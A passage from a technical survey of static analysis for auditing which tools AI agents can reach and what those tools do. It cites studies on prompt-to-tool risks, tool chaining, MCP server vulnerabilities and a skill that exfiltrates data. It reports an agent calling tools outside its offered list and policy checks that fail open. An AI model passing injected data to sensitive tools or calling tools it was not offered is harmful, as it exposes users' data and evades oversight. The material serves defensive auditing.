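A second, separate route of three calls to the same function raises the chance to $1 - (1 - 0.343)^2 \approx 0.57$. Real gaps aren't independent, because one unsupported feature can make the analysis miss many edges at once. Even so, 70% recall for edges doesn't imply 70% recall for reachable functions.

### Java and JavaScript

Java programmers declare types, which should make the problem easier. Sui, Dietrich and colleagues (2020) studied 31 real Java programs in *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice*. They recorded runs of the programs' own tests and automatically generated tests, then compared the recordings with static call graphs. Median recall was 88.4%. Turning on the best available support for dynamic features raised it to 93.5% but made the analysis much slower.

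Sui and colleagues found that native code and the Java virtual machine (the program that runs Java code) caused more of the gaps than reflection, Java's version of looking up a function by name. Some gaps came from objects that native code creates or passes on, and others from functions that the virtual machine calls by itself, with no call site in the program. An auditor who searches the source for reflection and finds none therefore can't assume that the call graph is complete.

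Call graphs appear to miss considerably more in Android apps, whose components the phone's operating system starts. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* ran 13 static tools on 1,000 apps and compared the results with recorded runs. On average, the tools missed 61% of the functions that ran. This figure counts functions rather than edges, so it isn't directly comparable with the Java figures.

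*Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) investigated why edges go missing. The researchers recorded each time a running web application created, copied or called a function. If the static graph lacked an edge for a call, they traced the function back through its copies until they found the step that the static analysis had missed, and noted which language feature was responsible. In their small example, an object holds a function under the name `MyPhone`, and the program calls that function with `obj["My" + "Phone"]()`. The static analysis records that the function is in `MyPhone`, but doesn't connect `MyPhone` to the call.

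Chakraborty and colleagues were surprised to find that many edges were missing because the analysis had no models for various built-in functions. Adding models raised recall by up to 5 percentage points. After that, computed property names were the largest cause of low recall, at 70%. Programs compute these names in many different ways, so probably no single technique would recover most of the missing edges.

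`eval` is more notorious than computed names, and Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) say in *In Defense of Soundiness* that very few JavaScript programs above a certain size avoid it entirely. However, Laursen and colleagues cite 2012 work by Jensen and others showing that many uses of `eval` are determinate, meaning they run the same text each time, so a single run is enough to find that text.

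These recall figures come from studies published between 2020 and 2024. More recently, *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth* (Zhong, Wold and Windmann, 2026) addresses calls that Java tools miss when there is no correct graph to compare with, which is the usual case. The older benchmarks are existing applications and libraries, presumably written mostly by people. A language model may use `getattr`, `eval` and callbacks more or less often than those people did, so a tool's recall on AI-written code could be higher or lower than its published figure. For a particular snippet, counting these features is more useful than relying on an average.

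### Soundiness

Livshits and colleagues introduced the word *soundy* for analyses that are sound except for certain well-known language features. A soundy analysis follows both branches of an `if` and considers every object that a variable may hold, but it may treat `eval` as doing nothing unless it can determine the code passed to it. Tool makers know they could handle `eval` soundly by assuming that it can do anything, but they don't because the results would be too imprecise to use. Livshits and colleagues knew of no realistic whole-program tool that avoided such compromises.

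A soundy list is guaranteed to be complete if the program and its libraries use none of the excluded features, but nearly every real program uses some of them. Livshits and colleagues complain that researchers mention their exclusions only in passing, often in a paper's implementation section, and ask them to state the exclusions clearly and measure their effect.

They also argue that most users, including security analyses, can tolerate unsoundness. This seems right for people looking for vulnerabilities, but not for an auditor who wants to rule out calls to `send_email`.

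Salis and colleagues illustrate the difference in a case study that looked for calls to two functions with known vulnerabilities, one in PyYAML, a library for reading data files, and one in Paramiko, a library for remote logins. PyCG found that 42 of 106 projects called the PyYAML function, and a developer can act on those reports without knowing PyCG's recall. It found no calls to the Paramiko function in 76 projects. PyCG's recall is around 70%, so that result alone would be weak evidence of safety. The researchers also checked by hand that PyCG hadn't missed a call.

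### Tracking types and strings

Better type inference recovers some of the missing edges. On application code, Jarvis reached 82%, compared with 76% for PyCG, mainly because it handles built-in types and control flow better. For instance, Jarvis finds the call in `telnum.split('-')`, which PyCG misses.

For `getattr(tools, name)(topic)`, type inference can determine what kind of object `tools` is. This narrows the possible targets from every function in the program to the functions in `tools`, but it doesn't show whether the call runs `search_web` or `send_email`.

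To choose, the analysis needs to know something about the string. Abadi and colleagues discuss this code from Python's standard library:

```python
method = 'visit_' + node.__class__.__name__
visitor = getattr(self, method, self.generic_visit)
return visitor(node)
```

The method name is `visit_` followed by the name of the node's class. If the analysis has found that `node` may belong to the classes `Name` and `If`, it can report only `visit_Name`, `visit_If` and the fallback `generic_visit`. In the running example, the analysis could also rule out `send_email` if the snippet put `"search_"` in front of whatever it read from the file.

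### Hints from partial execution

Laursen and colleagues get the missing strings by running parts of the program before the static analysis, a technique they call *approximate interpretation*. One run can reveal these strings because libraries such as Express usually initialize the same way regardless of user input.

The method loads each module and executes the functions it finds there, including ones that an ordinary run might never reach. It doesn't have realistic arguments for them, so it passes in a placeholder object. Calling the placeholder just returns the placeholder, so execution can continue. The method substitutes harmless functions for those that use files, use the network or start other programs. If a function loops or calls itself too many times, the method abandons it.

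Along the way, the method records hints. Suppose that a computed write stores the function $f$ under the name $k$ in the object $o$. The static analysis then adds

$$f \in pt(o[k])$$

to its constraints. For Express, the hints include the fact that `app` holds a particular function under "get", so the static analysis can resolve `app.get(...)`. A hint keeps the object, name and function together. If the analysis recorded only the possible names, it would have to allow every function under every name.

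Laursen and colleagues tried this on 141 JavaScript projects and found 55.1% more call edges on average. On the 36 projects for which they had recorded test runs, average recall rose from 75.9% to 88.1%, while precision fell by 1.5%. The best case was Connect, where recall rose from 40.1% to 98.0%. The extra step took 4.5 seconds per program on average.

These averages probably make the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers had to exclude 68 projects that the original static analysis couldn't finish with 30 gigabytes of memory. The method also reached only 60% of the functions in the programs. For Kraken, recall rose only from 37.1% to 41.6%. Laursen and colleagues looked into cases like this one and found that programs sometimes compute module names, which causes the static analysis to miss entire modules.

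They also counted 447 known vulnerabilities in the libraries that the 36 projects use. The original analysis reported 52 of them as reachable, and the hints raised this to 55. So the extra edges changed few of the conclusions, though a developer relying on the original list might have ignored the three added vulnerabilities.

Approximate interpretation wouldn't resolve the `getattr` call in the running example. The method replaces functions that read files, so `name` would be the placeholder, and the published version produces no hint when a name or object is the placeholder. The method works for names that are the same in every run, but this name depends on the file's contents.

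### Adding recorded calls

A simpler repair is to add the calls that testers have observed, which makes the new list $S \cup D$. Since the program can call every function in $D$, adding these functions never lowers precision or recall.

The improvement depends on the tests. Sui and colleagues found that the tests that came with the Java programs were significantly better at exposing dynamic behaviour than automatically generated ones, but an agent may write a snippet without any tests. Researchers also need separate runs for the evaluation, because if they add recorded calls to a list and then score it against the same recording, recall is 100% by construction.

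In the running example, a test with `search_web` in `next.txt` adds nothing to the list. Only a run with `send_email` in the file would add the missing tool, and by then the snippet has already called it. Before that run, an analyzer can report the line as an unresolved call and name the three tools it may run.

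## Which tools can an agent reach when a model chooses them?

Most agent programs contain a call much like `getattr(tools, name)(topic)`, except that the name comes from a language model instead of a file. The call usually sits inside the framework, in a loop along these lines:

```python
while True:
    reply = model(messages, offered_tools)
    if reply.tool is None:
        break
    result = registry[reply.tool](**reply.arguments)
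    messages.append(result)
```

The loop ends when a reply names no tool. Otherwise, the fifth line looks up the named function and runs it.

A dispatcher is the code that runs the tool the model chose. One agent can also hand control to another without a direct call. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep model neither dispatchers nor handoffs.

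An ordinary call-graph analysis does badly here even when it has the framework's source. If the source is missing, the graph has no edge from the agent to any tool. If the source is available, the analysis finds the fifth line but can't determine which values the string `reply.tool` may hold, so it has to include everything in `registry`. Because the framework uses the same line for every agent in the program, the analysis will also report that each agent may run all the other agents' tools, unless it keeps the agents' tables separate.

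### Assuming the model may choose any tool

Static analysis usually works out which tools the program offers to each agent's model and assumes that the model may pick any of them, rather than trying to predict its choice. The analysis must also follow handoffs, because an agent without an email tool may be able to pass the task to an agent that has one.

$B(a)$ is the set of tools bound to agent $a$, meaning those offered to its model. The analysis finds reachable agents the same way it finds reachable functions, but follows handoffs instead of calls. It then lists every tool in $B(a)$ for each reachable agent $a$.

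Assuming that the model could call any tool it is offered may lose less precision than one would expect. Little in the program's text stops the model from doing so, especially after a prompt injection.

The list is sound only if the analysis finds every binding and handoff and the dispatcher refuses names outside the agent's own list, but either condition may fail.

The list also doesn't show how often a tool may run. Hou and colleagues built a static analyser, IAL-Scan, to find agents that may never stop. In one project, Bisheng, the code calls the model again whenever its last reply contained a tool call, and each web search makes the conversation longer. The loop ends only when the model returns a reply without a tool call. IAL-Scan reported 74 such loops in 6,549 repositories, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand.

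### Building the graphs

*AgentFlow* describes a tool of the same name that recovers bindings and handoffs from Python source. Its worked example is a program that in outline looks like this:

```python
@function_tool
def web_search(query): ...

send_email = HostedMCPTool(require_approval="always")

ops = Agent(tools=[send_email])
research = Agent(tools=[web_search], handoffs=[ops])

Runner.run(research, request, session=notes)
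```

The user wants the program to find recent updates on something and notify a colleague. The program starts the agent `research`, whose only tool is `web_search`. But `research can hand over to `ops`, which can send email through an MCP server if someone approves the call. So a list of only the starting agent's tools would miss `send_email`, which the program can reach through the handoff.

AgentFlow first looks for framework constructs, the pieces of code that a framework treats specially. The decorator `@function_tool` turns `web_search` into a tool, `HostedMCPTool(...)` creates a tool that runs on an MCP server, and `Agent(...)` creates an agent and binds tools to it. The researchers wrote rules for 143 constructs in five frameworks. Each framework needs its own rules because the same idea takes different forms. For instance, a handoff in OpenAI's framework may be written in a LangGraph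 program as an edge between two workflow nodes.

Next, AgentFlow resolves aliases. The list `tools=[send_email]` contains a variable, so AgentFlow must find what the variable refers to. In the example, the definition is a few lines up, but it could be in another file, or a helper function could build the whole list. This is points-to analysis again, and AgentFlow uses an existing analyser, YASA, to do it. The output is a set of simple facts, such as that `research` may call `web_search`, that `research` may transfer control to `ops`, and that a call to `send_email` depends on an approval policy.

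AgentFlow uses these facts to build three graphs with the same nodes, which are the program's agents, prompts, models, tools, memories and control policies (such as approval steps). The paper calls the combination an agent dependency graph.

| Graph | An edge means that | Edges in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | one thing is attached to another | `research` – `web_search`, `ops` – `send_email`, approval – `send_email` |
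| Control flow | execution may pass from one to the other | `research` → `web_search`, `research` → `ops` → approval → `send_email` |
| Data flow | information may pass from one to the other | `web_search` → `research` → `ops` → `send_email` |

The last row is probably the most worrying, since text from a web page can end up in an outgoing email. The text can also get there through the shared session `notes`, because `ops` may read whatever `research` writes in them, even if the handoff message is harmless.

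An auditor can check the approval step by deleting its node from the control-flow graph and recomputing what `research` can reach. If `send_email` is no longer reachable, every modelled path from `research` to it goes through approval. If another agent in the program had the same email tool without `require_approval`, and `research` could reach that agent, `send_email` would still be reachable.

### What AgentFlow found in 5,399 programs

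AgentFlow searched 5,399 agent programs from GitHub for what the paper calls prompt-to-tool risks. It reports a risk if a prompt can influence an agent through the data-flow graph, the agent can reach a sensitive tool through the control-flow graph, and the agent supplies that tool's arguments. Under the paper's definition, a path that goes through an approval step still counts.

AgentFlow reported 4,357 findings in 238 programs, or 4.4%. The most common sensitive action was sending data out of the program (129 programs), followed by file access (74), database queries (42) and running commands or code (41). Some programs contained more than one of these actions. The median program took 14 seconds to analyse.

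| Framework | Programs | Flagged | Share flagged | Constructs modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain/LangGraph | 3,823 | 133 | 3.5% | 27 |
| CrewAI | 947 | 10 | 1.1% | 15 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 442 | 63 | 14.3% | 48 |
| LlamaIndex | 146 | 27 | 18.5% | 22 |
| Semantic Kernel | 41 | 5 | 12.2% | 31 |

It would be rash to conclude that CrewAI programs are the safest. CrewAI also has the fewest modelled constructs, so AgentFlow may simply understand less of those programs. (The number of constructs can't be the whole explanation, since LlamaIndex has the second fewest and the highest share.)

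Two of the researchers read the source code behind 100 of the reports and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, there was a real path from the prompt to the tool, but AgentFlow had misjudged what the tool does. Thirteen of these tools accessed local files without writing or deleting anything, seven ran read-only database queries, and five were calculators too restricted to run general code. So 98 of the 100 reports had a valid path, which is enough for someone who only wants to know which tools an agent may call. Whether a read-only tool is dangerous also depends on the agent's other tools, since reading a private file is fairly harmless unless the same agent can also send email.

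The researchers also checked 100 agents that had sensitive tools but that AgentFlow hadn't reported, and found 9 real risks. Computing recall requires knowing how many unreported agents there are, so this result doesn't mean that recall was 91%.

Suppose AgentFlow reports 1,000 agents, of which 730 are real risks. If there are another 1,000 unreported agents with sensitive tools, 9% of them makes 90 missed risks, and recall is

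$$\frac{730}{730 + 90} \approx 89\%.$$

If there are 20,000 unreported agents, the same 9% means 1,800 missed risks, and recall is $730/2530 \approx 29\%$. The audit is consistent with either. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 16%. And if the researchers drew the sample from agents that AgentFlow detected, the sample can't include risks in agents that it did not detect.

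### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is an inventory of a program's components. A company can use one to check whether it ships a library with a known vulnerability. AgentFlow produces a version for agents that lists agents, models, prompts, tools and memories, and records which belongs to which. Without those records, an auditor who saw two agents and `send_email` in the inventory couldn't tell which agent may send email.

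The researchers compared AgentFlow with three existing inventory tools on 100 programs. AgentFlow analysed 98 of them and found 2,295 components and 1,008 relationships. The tool from the company Trusera listed 3,615 components, but most were models and software packages, and none were agents or tools. Cisco's tool found 141 components and 22 relationships, nearly all between agents and models. The third, Drako, listed agents and tools, but not which agents had which tools.

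AgentFlow's inventories contain 565 tools but only 403 pairs of an agent and a tool, so at least 162 of the tools belong to no agent on the list. Perhaps no agent uses them, or AgentFlow failed to find the agent that does. The published definition pairs an agent with everything it can reach in the component graph, whose edges have no direction. Taken literally, it would pair `ops` with `web_search` by following the handoff backwards, although `ops` can't call `web_search`. The control-flow graph is therefore the safer source for a list of reachable tools.

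Two simpler tools, Agentic Radar and Agent-Wiz, try to recover the structure of an agent program mostly from its syntax tree. This works when a program spells everything out in one place. But if the code has `Agent(tools=my_tools)`, the tree contains only the name `my_tools`, and finding out what it holds takes alias resolution. *AgentFlow* reports this comparison on 60 programs:

| Tool | Programs analysed | Agents found | Tools found | Data-flow edges |
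|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Wiz | 60 | 284 | 35 | none |
| Agentic Radar | 31 | 149 | 54 | none |
| AgentFlow | 59 | 738 | 314 | 1,222 |

These counts of what each analyzer reported were not checked against a correct answer, and AgentFlow's developers ran the test. Even so, Agent-Wiz found only 35 tools in 60 programs that apparently contain hundreds, so its lists would be a poor basis for concluding that an agent cannot call a given tool. Its advantage is that it supports ten frameworks.

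### Which tools can feed one another?

Two tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a user asks an agent to email an auditor the date of a payment. The agent calls `read_file`, which returns the whole transaction record, including the card number, and then passes all of it to `send_email`. The auditor receives the card number even though both tools worked correctly and nobody attacked the agent. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar example from a real agent.

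In principle, any tool can feed any other, because every result goes to the model and the model writes every argument. An agent with 36 tools has $36 \times 35 = 1{,}260$ ordered pairs and $36 \times 35 \times 34 = 42{,}840$ chains of three different tools. Listing them all is sound, but the list is so long that it is nearly useless to a reviewer, so researchers have looked for ways to shorten it.

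AgentRaft, which Lin and colleagues built, first compares types. It keeps a pair of tools if the first tool's output type is the same as the second's input type, contains it, is part of it, or can be converted to it. Because many tools take and return text, this leaves many pairs that make no sense, such as `read_email` followed by `read_file`. AgentRaft therefore uses a language model to judge from the tools' descriptions whether the output of one makes sense as input to the other.

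Lin and colleagues tested this on four agents with 107 tools in their graphs. Out of roughly 2,900 possible pairs, AgentRaft reported 312 links, of which 301 were correct (96.5% precision). It missed 20 links (93.8% recall), mostly ones involving dependencies or data formats that the tools' descriptions didn't mention.

These figures measure the graph against the links that make sense, which are only some of the possible links. A prompt injection may well lead a model to pass data between tools that no sensible task would combine. The graph is a good guide to where ordinary use can go wrong, but an auditor can't use it to conclude that data from `read_file` will never reach `send_email`.

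AgentRaft deals with the remaining surplus by running the agent. It takes every path in the graph from a tool that retrieves user data to one that sends data to a third party, 608 chains in all, and writes five prompts for each. About 94% of the prompts led the agent through the intended chain. Three language models then voted on whether the agent had sent more data than the user asked for and the task needed. They judged that it had done so at least once on 347 of the chains (57%).

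This figure applies more to a test setup than to agents in use. Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 tools from a public directory to see which kinds were common, but they tested their own agents, which had 121 functions in total. They also filled the agents' files with invented personal data.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) instead works backwards from tools whose code can pass their input to a sensitive operation, such as running a command. It looks for tools that could supply that input, then for tools that could supply input to those. It includes links through files and databases as well as direct links from one tool's output to another's input. For example, an agent may download a script, save it with `write_file`, and later run the saved file. No output passes directly from `write_file` to the tool that runs the file, so a comparison of types alone could easily miss the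 connection.

These rules also produce too many chains, so a language model again discards those that no plausible task would follow. ChainFuzzer then writes a prompt for each remaining chain and runs the agent. If the agent strays from the chain, ChainFuzzer compares the run's record with the chain, repairs the prompt and tries again. It repeats this until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. In a sample of 200 chains, the original prompts succeeded in 27% of runs and the repaired prompts in 95%.

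Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools. It extracted 2,388 chains, found reliable prompts for 2,213, and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the agents. Of these vulnerabilities, 302 needed more than one tool, so testing each tool separately would have missed most of them. The work took 68 hours of computing, or 3.4 hours per agent, compared with seconds for AgentFlow.

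The researchers checked 200 chains by hand and found that 714 of the 740 links (96.5%) and 183 of the whole chains (91.5%) were correct. There is no recall figure, so it is unknown how many dangerous chains the rules or the language model missed. A chain that ChainFuzzer fails to exploit may still be exploitable with a better prompt.

### Where a model's output becomes an action

All of these methods concentrate on the moment when a model picks a tool. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, looked more widely at what programs do with model output. They searched 40 popular open-source agent systems and found 496 places where the program calls a model. Language-model agents traced where each part of the reply went, and human reviewers checked the results, some in full and some by sample. Out of 917 outputs, 437 (48%) either influenced which operations the program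 ran next or were themselves run as code. The program put these outputs to use in four main ways:

| What the output does | Outputs | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the next action or tool | 140 | 26 | Codex runs the chosen tool |
| Steers the program through free text | 139 | 20 | Aider adds any file that the reply names to the chat |
| Gives a verdict or score | 72 | 17 | Gemini CLI blocks a tool call |
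| Runs as code | 66 | 9 | Khoj runs Python that the model wrote |

Choosing a tool is only about a third of the problem. An ordinary call graph already handles many of the verdicts, because it includes both branches of an `if` that depends on the model's reply. Code that the model writes is much harder to handle. A list of bound tools gives almost no information about what that code may call, so someone has to analyse the code itself once it exists.

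The study also shows that a model can run tools it wasn't offered. In the loop at the start of this section, the program offers the model `offered_tools` but looks up the reply in `registry`, so the model can run any tool that is only in `registry`. According to Weng and colleagues, the agent Goose accepts the names of such tools. They also tested JARVIS, an agent unrelated to the call-graph tool of that name. In all five runs, with no attacker involved, it chose a tool from outside its list of candidates because the model made up identifiers that happened to exist in the full catalogue. The researchers found actions that ran without an adequate check of this kind at 103 of the 496 places, in 28 of the 40 systems.

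An analyser should therefore use the dispatcher's table for $B(a)$, unless it can show that the dispatcher rejects every tool name the program didn't offer. For an agent like Goose, the list of offered tools leaves out tools that the dispatcher would still run, which is the omission an auditor worries about.

Auditors should be equally suspicious of approval steps. Gemini CLI has an optional check in which a model judges whether a tool call complies with a security policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the code allows the call. Five of the function's six return paths allow it. In another agent, Skyvern, the policy check correctly denied a click, but the code that performs the click didn't check the result. In both cases, a graph like AgentFlow's could show a policy node before the action, but the node is only evidence that a check exists, so the auditor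 still has to read the check.

### What the source code leaves out

Some bindings aren't in the program's text. An agent may load tools from a configuration file or add them during a task, which causes the same problem as a dynamic import. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their graph needs frequent rechecking if an agent's tools change at runtime.

Tools on remote servers are harder to analyze. In the research example, the source code contains the email server's label and address, but the server determines which tools it offers. Its owner can add a tool or change what an existing one does without changing the agent program, so a correct list of tools could become wrong with no changed file for the auditor to notice. Even if the tool names stay fixed, what a remote tool does internally depends on code that the auditor may never see.

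Home-made orchestration leaves a different kind of gap, because the source contains the information in a form the analyser doesn't recognise. A developer can write a loop like the one at the start of this section in a few minutes, without a framework. AgentFlow would find no `Agent(...)` and no decorator, and might report nothing. The nine risks it missed in the audit mainly involved such cases, including dynamically bound tools and custom wrappers around commands. AgentFlow also excludes finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, and it covers only Python. Weng and colleagues note a related problem in their own search, where dynamic dispatch and reflection can hide the place where a program calls a model. Their reviewers added some places that the automatic search had missed.

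In all these cases, the analyser should report an unresolved call, because an empty result could mean either that the agent has no tools or that the analysis failed to find them. For a home-made loop, it can often do a little better by using ordinary points-to analysis to list every function that can get into `registry`. That list will probably mix the tools of different agents, but it can include `send_email` where a framework-specific analyser reports nothing.

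## What can a tool's own code do?

Once an auditor knows which tools an agent can reach, the next thing to find out is what each tool does when it runs. The developer writes a tool's name and description for the model to read, and nothing makes the code match them. Suppose the description of `search_web` is "Searches the web" and its code is:

```python
def search_web(query):
    save_history(query)
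    return requests.get(SEARCH_URL + query).text

def save_history(query):
    subprocess.run(f"echo {query} >> history.txt", shell=True)
```

The search tool calls `requests.get` to fetch a web page, as expected. It also calls `subprocess.run`, which passes a line of text to the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. The developer used this second call only to keep a history of searches, but it lets the tool run commands.

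### Carrying labels up the call graph

An analyser can work out these effects for all the tools at once. Someone first labels the library functions whose effects matter. Here `requests.get` is labelled "network" and `subprocess.run` is labelled "run programs". The analyser then copies each label along the call graph from a function to its callers. `save_history` gets "run programs", and `search_web` ends up with both labels.

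Write $L(f)$ for the labels that people gave to $f$ directly and $E$ for the set of call-graph edges. The effects of each function are the smallest sets that satisfy

$$\text{eff}(f) = L(f) \cup \bigcup_{(f,g) \in E} \text{eff}(g).$$

The analyser computes this as another fixed point, starting from $\text{eff}(f) = L(f)$. Each label crosses each edge at most once, so 15 labels and 100,000 edges take at most 1.5 million steps, which is little work for a computer.

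The list depends on both the graph and the labels. If the graph lacks the edge from `search_web` to `save_history`, or nobody labelled `subprocess.run`, "run programs" will be missing. The list also doesn't show that the command writes to `history.txt`, because the analyser reads only Python and the command is written in shell language.

### Capslock

Google's tool Capslock does this for Go programs. The announcement, Google's *Capslock* (2023), is about dependencies, the outside packages that a program imports. A logging library, for instance, shouldn't need to run arbitrary code. Capslock calls its labels capabilities, but they aren't capabilities in the narrower computer security sense of values that code must hold to produce an effect.

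Capslock labels Go's standard library by package first and then by function. Everything in the `os` package gets a catch-all label for operating-system access, unless a function has its own label. For example, `os.Chown`, which changes a file's owner, is labelled `FILES`. The package default is a good idea because it also covers functions that nobody has considered. The label `SAFE` ends the search at that function, so a mistaken `SAFE` would hide the effects of everything the function calls.

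When Capslock can't follow a call, it reports the feature that caused the difficulty as a separate effect, instead of ignoring the call or assuming it can do anything. According to Capslock's *Caveats*, reflection, unsafe pointers, C code and starting other programs all get such labels, so the user can see where the analysis stopped. In at least one case, Capslock gives no warning. If two parts of a program change certain variables at the same time, the program can end up calling any library function.

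Capslock also over-approximates. If a function reads a file only when its argument is `true`, a caller that always passes `false` still gets the `FILES` label.

Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* lists what the tool found in malicious code from a 2022 attack. One small function had six labels: running programs, files, network, operating system, reading system state and modifying system state. It sent environment variables (settings that often include passwords) over the network and ran commands from a remote source. On the same page, an ordinary project that uses git and a database has all of these labels except modifying system state. The malicious function was suspicious because it had so many effects for its size, which a reviewer can notice but can't tell from the labels alone.

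### Comparing two versions

A change in the list can be more informative than the full list. Capslock can save its results for one version of a package and report which labels differ in the next. If version 1 of `search_web` has only "network" and version 2 also has "run programs", a reviewer can ask Capslock for the call path that added the label and read the few functions on it.

These alerts are fairly rare. In *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev*, McClintock and Dethridge report that less than 2% of updates to Go packages add a new label, so someone responsible for 500 updates would have fewer than ten to look at first. They also found that 9% of Go packages can start other programs through a dependency, so a fixed rule against starting other programs would be impractical. A third-party program, git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026), automates the comparison by keeping an approved list next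 to the code and failing the project's automatic checks if the list changes.

An unchanged list is weaker evidence than a changed one. For example, `search_web` already has the network label, so a new version could send a copy of every query to a second address without changing the list. The 2% figure covers updates in general, and finding out how many malicious updates add a label would take a separate study.

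### Three tools with the same effect

Here are three tools like the ones in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*:

```python
def tool_a(command):
    run(command)

def tool_b(command):
    command = "git status"
    run(command)

def tool_c(command):
    if command in ALLOWED:
        run(command)
```

All three tools get the label "run programs", but `tool_a` runs whatever the model writes, `tool_b` ignores its input and always runs the same harmless command, and `tool_c` runs only commands on an allowlist.

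To tell them apart, an analyser needs taint analysis, which traces whether data from an untrusted source can reach a sensitive operation. AgentSecGraph, the analyser in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, works backwards from each sensitive operation through the assignments that produced its arguments. In `tool_b` it reaches the fixed text and stops. In `tool_c` it reaches the agent's input and also records a possible guard. It doesn't check whether the guard is adequate. If `ALLOWED` included `bash`, which starts a shell, the guard might provide very little protection.

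The study applied AgentSecGraph to 67 repositories of agent software and found 23,866 candidate operations. For 9,821 of them (41.15%) it found evidence that a recognised source could influence the operation, and for 3,075 (12.88%) it found a possible guard. The other 59% may still be reachable from the agent's input, because the analysis is local and can lose track of a value that passes through a helper function. Its tracing is also weaker in JavaScript and TypeScript than in Python. It found a source for 84% of the operations that write files but for only 2% of those that control a browser, a gap that probably reflects the analyser's limits more than a real difference between the operations. Not all the candidates belong to agent tools, and AgentSecGraph found explicit signs of an agent framework around only 749 of them.

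The study also has a separate reference set of 22 behaviours reproduced in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and 20 had protections or limits on their use that made them acceptable under the conditions tested. These cases came from targeted checks, so 1 in 22 isn't an estimate of how often sensitive operations are vulnerable. But they do illustrate that tools can often have powerful effects for good reason. The study is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its only author, Hang Cui, built both the analyser and the collection of repositories.

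### What else an auditor can look at

A tool's effects depend partly on things outside its code, such as its settings. A `read_file` tool gets the label "files" whether its settings limit it to one folder or give it the whole disk. Agent Audit, a scanner that Zhang and colleagues built and tested on their own 22 samples, therefore combines data-flow analysis with checks of configuration files, stored passwords and keys, and excessive privileges. It links each finding to a line of code or a configuration entry, so a developer can tell which to fix.

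An auditor can also watch the tool run. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, compare four kinds of evidence, each more expensive to get than the one before:

| Evidence | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What the developer claims the tool does | Anything the developer leaves out |
| System calls (a program's requests to the operating system) | File access, network connections and programs started | Whether a connection is normal use or a leak of data |
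| Trial run with stand-in services | The effects that the tool actually had | Behaviour that the trial didn't trigger |
| Source code | Hidden behaviour and behaviour that needs a particular condition | Whether a powerful effect is justified |

Ravindran and Deochake made their own test set of eight benign tools and eight malicious variants of real open-source tools. The variants kept the original descriptions and outward behaviour. The researchers then wrote logical rules for deciding from the evidence whether to admit a tool. A simple rule of this kind rejects any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network.

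The rules did best without the source code, using only the other three kinds of evidence. They reached 88% accuracy and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.86 for rejecting tools. If every verdict was a plain yes or no, these two figures together imply that the rules rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the benign ones. Adding source analysis exposed more high-risk behaviour, but the rules then blocked more benign tools that had powerful effects.

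The source code is still worth analyzing, because the extra evidence made the list of effects more complete. The problem came from rules that treated a powerful effect as a sign of malice. With 16 tools, one changed verdict moves the accuracy by about 6 percentage points, so the ranking of the four kinds of evidence could easily change on a larger set.

### MCP servers

Capslock has versions for Go, Rust and Java, but nearly 80% of the MCP servers collected in *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) are written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. The paper's analyser, MCP-BiFlow, handles those three languages.

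An analyser first has to find where each tool's code begins. In a sample of 100 Python servers, 54 declared their tools with a decorator, which is easy to recognise. Among 100 servers in JavaScript or TypeScript, 44 had one handler that receives every request and branches on the tool's name. If an analyser starts from that handler for every tool, it attributes the effects of all the tools to each one, so a tool that reads notes may appear to run commands. MCP-BiFlow follows only the branch for the tool in question. In a test without this step, confirmed findings fell from 424 to 287.

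MCP-BiFlow then traces data in two directions. One is from the request to a sensitive operation. A server called `mcp-server-text-editor`, for example, offers a tool for viewing and editing files. If the path it receives is a folder, the tool lists the contents by putting the path into a shell command. It checks only that the path is absolute, meaning that it starts from the top of the file system, and an absolute path can still contain characters that the shell treats as instructions. (In the published code the path must also be an existing folder, so an attacker would need one with a suitable name.)

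Data can also flow the other way, from outside content to the tool's result, which the model will read. This can expose private data or carry a prompt injection. A related case is `search-solodit-mcp`, a server that fetches published security reports. It passes part of each downloaded report to `eval`, so whoever controls that text can run code on the machine. A sound list of this tool's effects can't be short, because it has to include everything that code could do.

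Hou and her co-authors collected 32 known vulnerabilities from public security notices as a test set. MCP-BiFlow found 30 of them, compared with 11 for MCPScan, the best of four existing tools, and 1 for CodeQL. The paper's text and table differ on which two MCP-BiFlow missed. Every case in the set is vulnerable, so the test gives a recall figure (94%) but no precision figure.

The researchers also ran it on 15,452 servers from public registries. After merging near-duplicates, they had 549 groups of findings in 424 servers. Manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers, and 111 of the paths led to code execution. In the first review, reviewers most often rejected a finding because the user's input didn't really control where a request went. The 87 servers are about 0.6% of the total, but the true share is probably higher, because this counts only what one analyser found and strict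 reviewers accepted. The researchers also assumed that developers are honest but make mistakes, and they didn't look for code written to escape detection.

### Why a skill can do more than its scripts

According to *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent picks a skill by its short description, reads its instructions, and then follows them by running scripts or taking other actions.

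One real skill, `deep-work`, is supposed to record and chart a user's periods of focused work. Its instructions for the agent also include sending the report to someone on Telegram, and collecting details of the computer, its network settings and its command history to send out.

A call graph of a skill's scripts can miss actions like these altogether, and even a skill with no scripts can cause the agent to send a file off the machine. A sentence such as "send the report to this address" contains no call site, but the agent's model reads it and then calls `send_email` or writes a snippet that sends the data. The call happens in the agent program, through the same dispatcher as every other tool call.

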